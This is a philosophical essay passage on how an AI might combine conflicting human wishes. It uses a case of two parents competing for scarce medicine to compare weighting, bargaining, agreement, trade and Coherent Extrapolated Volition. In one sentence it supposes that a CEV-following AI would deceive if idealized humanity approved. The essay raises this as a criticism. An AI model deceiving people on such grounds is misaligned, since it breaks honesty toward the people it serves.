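Wishes can be combined in ways other than adding them up. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists equal weighting, consensus, random choice and helping the worst-off among the alternatives, and notes that they express different normative priorities. The differences show up even with two parents. Suppose Maria and Tom, the parents from the case based on Parfit's argument, both want an AI to give their own child ten doses of a scarce medicine. Each dose would do either child the same amount of good.

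If each parent gives weight 10 to their own child and 1 to the other's, summing the weights gives each child 11. The AI then gives the medicine to whichever child would benefit more, even if the difference is slight, as an impartial doctor would. But if Maria loves her daughter twice as intensely and gives her weight 20, the totals are 21 and 11, and the girl gets all ten doses. Tom's son gets none because his father's feelings are milder. The AI could instead give each parent the same total influence, but only if its designers had already decided that parents should count equally.

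**Bargaining** takes account of what would happen if the parents failed to agree. A common rule, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, splits the gains from agreement equally in a simple case like this one. The shares depend heavily on the alternative:

| If there is no agreement | Daughter's doses | Son's doses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither child gets any medicine | 5 | 5 |
| Maria can seize four doses for her daughter | 7 | 3 |
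| Tom can do her daughter harm equal to losing four doses | 3 | 7 |

If Maria can seize four doses, her daughter starts from 4 and the parents split the other six. If Tom can harm the girl instead, she starts from −4, so there are 14 units to gain and each child gains seven. Tom's son does better because his father is willing to hurt a child, and Tom never has to carry out the threat. Maria is easy to threaten because she loves her daughter. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar case in which Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. They consider threats a serious danger in any future that depends on bargaining, because carrying out even a small number of them could destroy much of that future's value.

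An AI might try to make bargaining fairer by giving each person an equal chance of deciding everything if they can't all agree. Arbital reports an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to put everyone else in a hell that would be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. Without an agreement, the others have a 99 per cent chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1 per cent chance of hell, worth −100, for an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. They would prefer an agreement that gives them nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start bargaining from such a lottery.

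**Acting only on agreement** avoids these problems. Maria's and Tom's wishes conflict, so the AI acts on neither. But it can't let the medicine expire, because both parents would hate that. They might agree to toss a coin or divide the doses equally. Arbital suggests something like a coin toss for two people who want different kinds of juice.

They may find it easier to agree on general rules. Neither would accept a rule that put the other's child first, and both would probably resist one that forbade them to favour their own. But both could accept a rule that lets all parents look after their own children with their own time and money. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolated humanity should choose a few background rules and not manage the details of people's lives, and this rule would fit that view well. A partialist could support it without accepting an impartial principle, since Maria can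 want it for her daughter's sake and Tom for his son's.

The agreement might extend to a special obligation. Children would presumably want parents who are obliged to care for them, and few parents would object to a duty they already accept. The agreement would probably also have limits. A child without parents gains nothing from the permission and could strongly oppose it unless someone had a duty to look after him too. He also has reason to object to a rule that lets rich parents spend without limit on their own children, because leaving people alone with what they have favors children who start with much more.

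### Convergence, trade and compromise

All these rules would matter less if reflection led people to the same views. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this will happen. They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to promote it. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them so strange that they avoid learning them or don't act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have no obvious reason to reach the same views. They also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give their initial intuitions.

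On this view, present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Most parents now want their children to be healthy and educated, which helps with almost any kind of life. If technology made health and education easy to provide, one mother might care most about her son's faith and another about giving her son abilities that no human has had.

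The forum post *CEV* argues that more extrapolation could make coherence harder. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but each one's paradise might be hell for the others. The post suggests finding what people agree on before extrapolating. This would help ordinary family loyalty, because people already widely agree that parents should look after their own children, but it would also better protect prejudices that are common now. One reply to the post argues that many of these differences come from fantasy and would shrink if people imagined actually living in their paradises.

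Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is strongest against the exact agreement they think a nearly ideal future would require. People could disagree forever about which experiences are best and still agree to let Maria raise her daughter.

They place more hope in trade between people who still disagree. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill imagines environmentalists who keep the Earth as it is while utilitarians spread happiness to distant galaxies. Loyal parents might be good trading partners too. If Maria wants only a long and happy life for her daughter, a very rich civilisation could provide it with a small share of its resources, and people who agreed with Godwin could use nearly all the rest to help strangers.

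The trade fails if Maria wants her daughter to have more than everyone else, or always wants more for her. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with similar aims can find it hardest to compromise, like two worshippers who both care most about worship but have different gods. Two parents who each want their child to be the richest person alive are in the same position. Wealth alone may also not make people more generous to outsiders. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion and their philanthropy at about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion a year their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

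Trade also needs several parties with something to offer. If a few people hold all the power, their children may do very well from the bargain, while an orphan may have nobody to bargain for him.

### Whether there is a shared goal to find

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object to any search for a common goal. They think that CEV treats moral disagreement as the product of misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that people's better selves would reject. They prefer Michael Walzer's (1994) view that people have the "thick" morality of their own culture, full of particular customs, and do not build it on a core that everyone shares. A woman may feel that missing her uncle's funeral is as wrong as stealing, and may not notice that other cultures condemn stealing but don't mind a missed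 funeral.

This is a good objection to treating "look after your family" as an answer. People from different cultures might agree with it and still disagree about whether a second cousin counts, or whether a son owes more to his parents than to his wife. Growing up together might settle these questions only by replacing everyone's customs with new ones.

The criticism is less fair to Yudkowsky. In a story of his that Leibo and colleagues cite, religious terrorists who are building an AI ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist in their position. The two sides agree only on a procedure, and the terrorists still hope that it will lead everyone to Islam. Leibo and colleagues instead read the story as one in which the two sides discover that they share one extrapolated volition. CEV is a way of finding out whether people would agree, and Yudkowsky allowed that they might not.

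Leibo and colleagues want AI developers to ask how people who disagree can live together. They answer that societies depend on norms, courts and legislatures to settle conflicts between people who never come to share values. Maria and Tom's coin toss is a small example. But norms can settle a conflict unjustly. Leibo and colleagues note that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that women still do more than their share of thankless tasks at work. A family that leaves all the care of elderly parents to its daughters may have little conflict, but the daughters would need some further standard to show that the arrangement was unfair. Reflection is one way to look for that standard.

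Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also want to avoid a single answer for everyone. They propose many AI systems with many centres of oversight, and want users to decide which of their own long-term aims an AI should support. One woman could ask her AI to make sure she visits her brother, and another could ask to be held to a charity pledge. This is an attractive way to handle a person's own evenings and savings, but it does not settle who gets the ten doses, because Maria's AI and Tom's AI would still have to sum, bargain or agree.

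### Loyalties an AI should not serve

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make the opposite complaint, that CEV gives people's wishes too much authority. They argue that AI should serve people's aspirations and not their flaws. They call CEV "volitional all the way down" because its only test of what is right is what people would want. If idealized humanity approved of some kind of deception, an AI following CEV would deceive. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they defend as conditions for the success of almost any set of goals. Within those limits, the AI could adapt to different values.

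Some of the wishes they would exclude are loyalties. In surveys of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, was common. An AI that followed local preferences might help a manager hire his nephew over a better candidate. But the surveys don't show that people approve of *wasta*. Someone who says it is everywhere may be complaining about it, and Kazeev and Phan themselves call its use a rational response to bad institutions. CEV might therefore exclude it too, if people who use connections would rather live where nobody needed them.

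The limits work well for favours that involve someone else's property or a public office, and they match Hooker's distinction between what a person owns and what she holds in trust. Kazeev and Phan also leave room for family ties, and they call advice incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on relatives in old age. But they offer no guidance on how much of her own money a mother may spend on her child while strangers go hungry. Their AI would refuse to help Maria bribe a headteacher, but it would help her choose an expensive private school.
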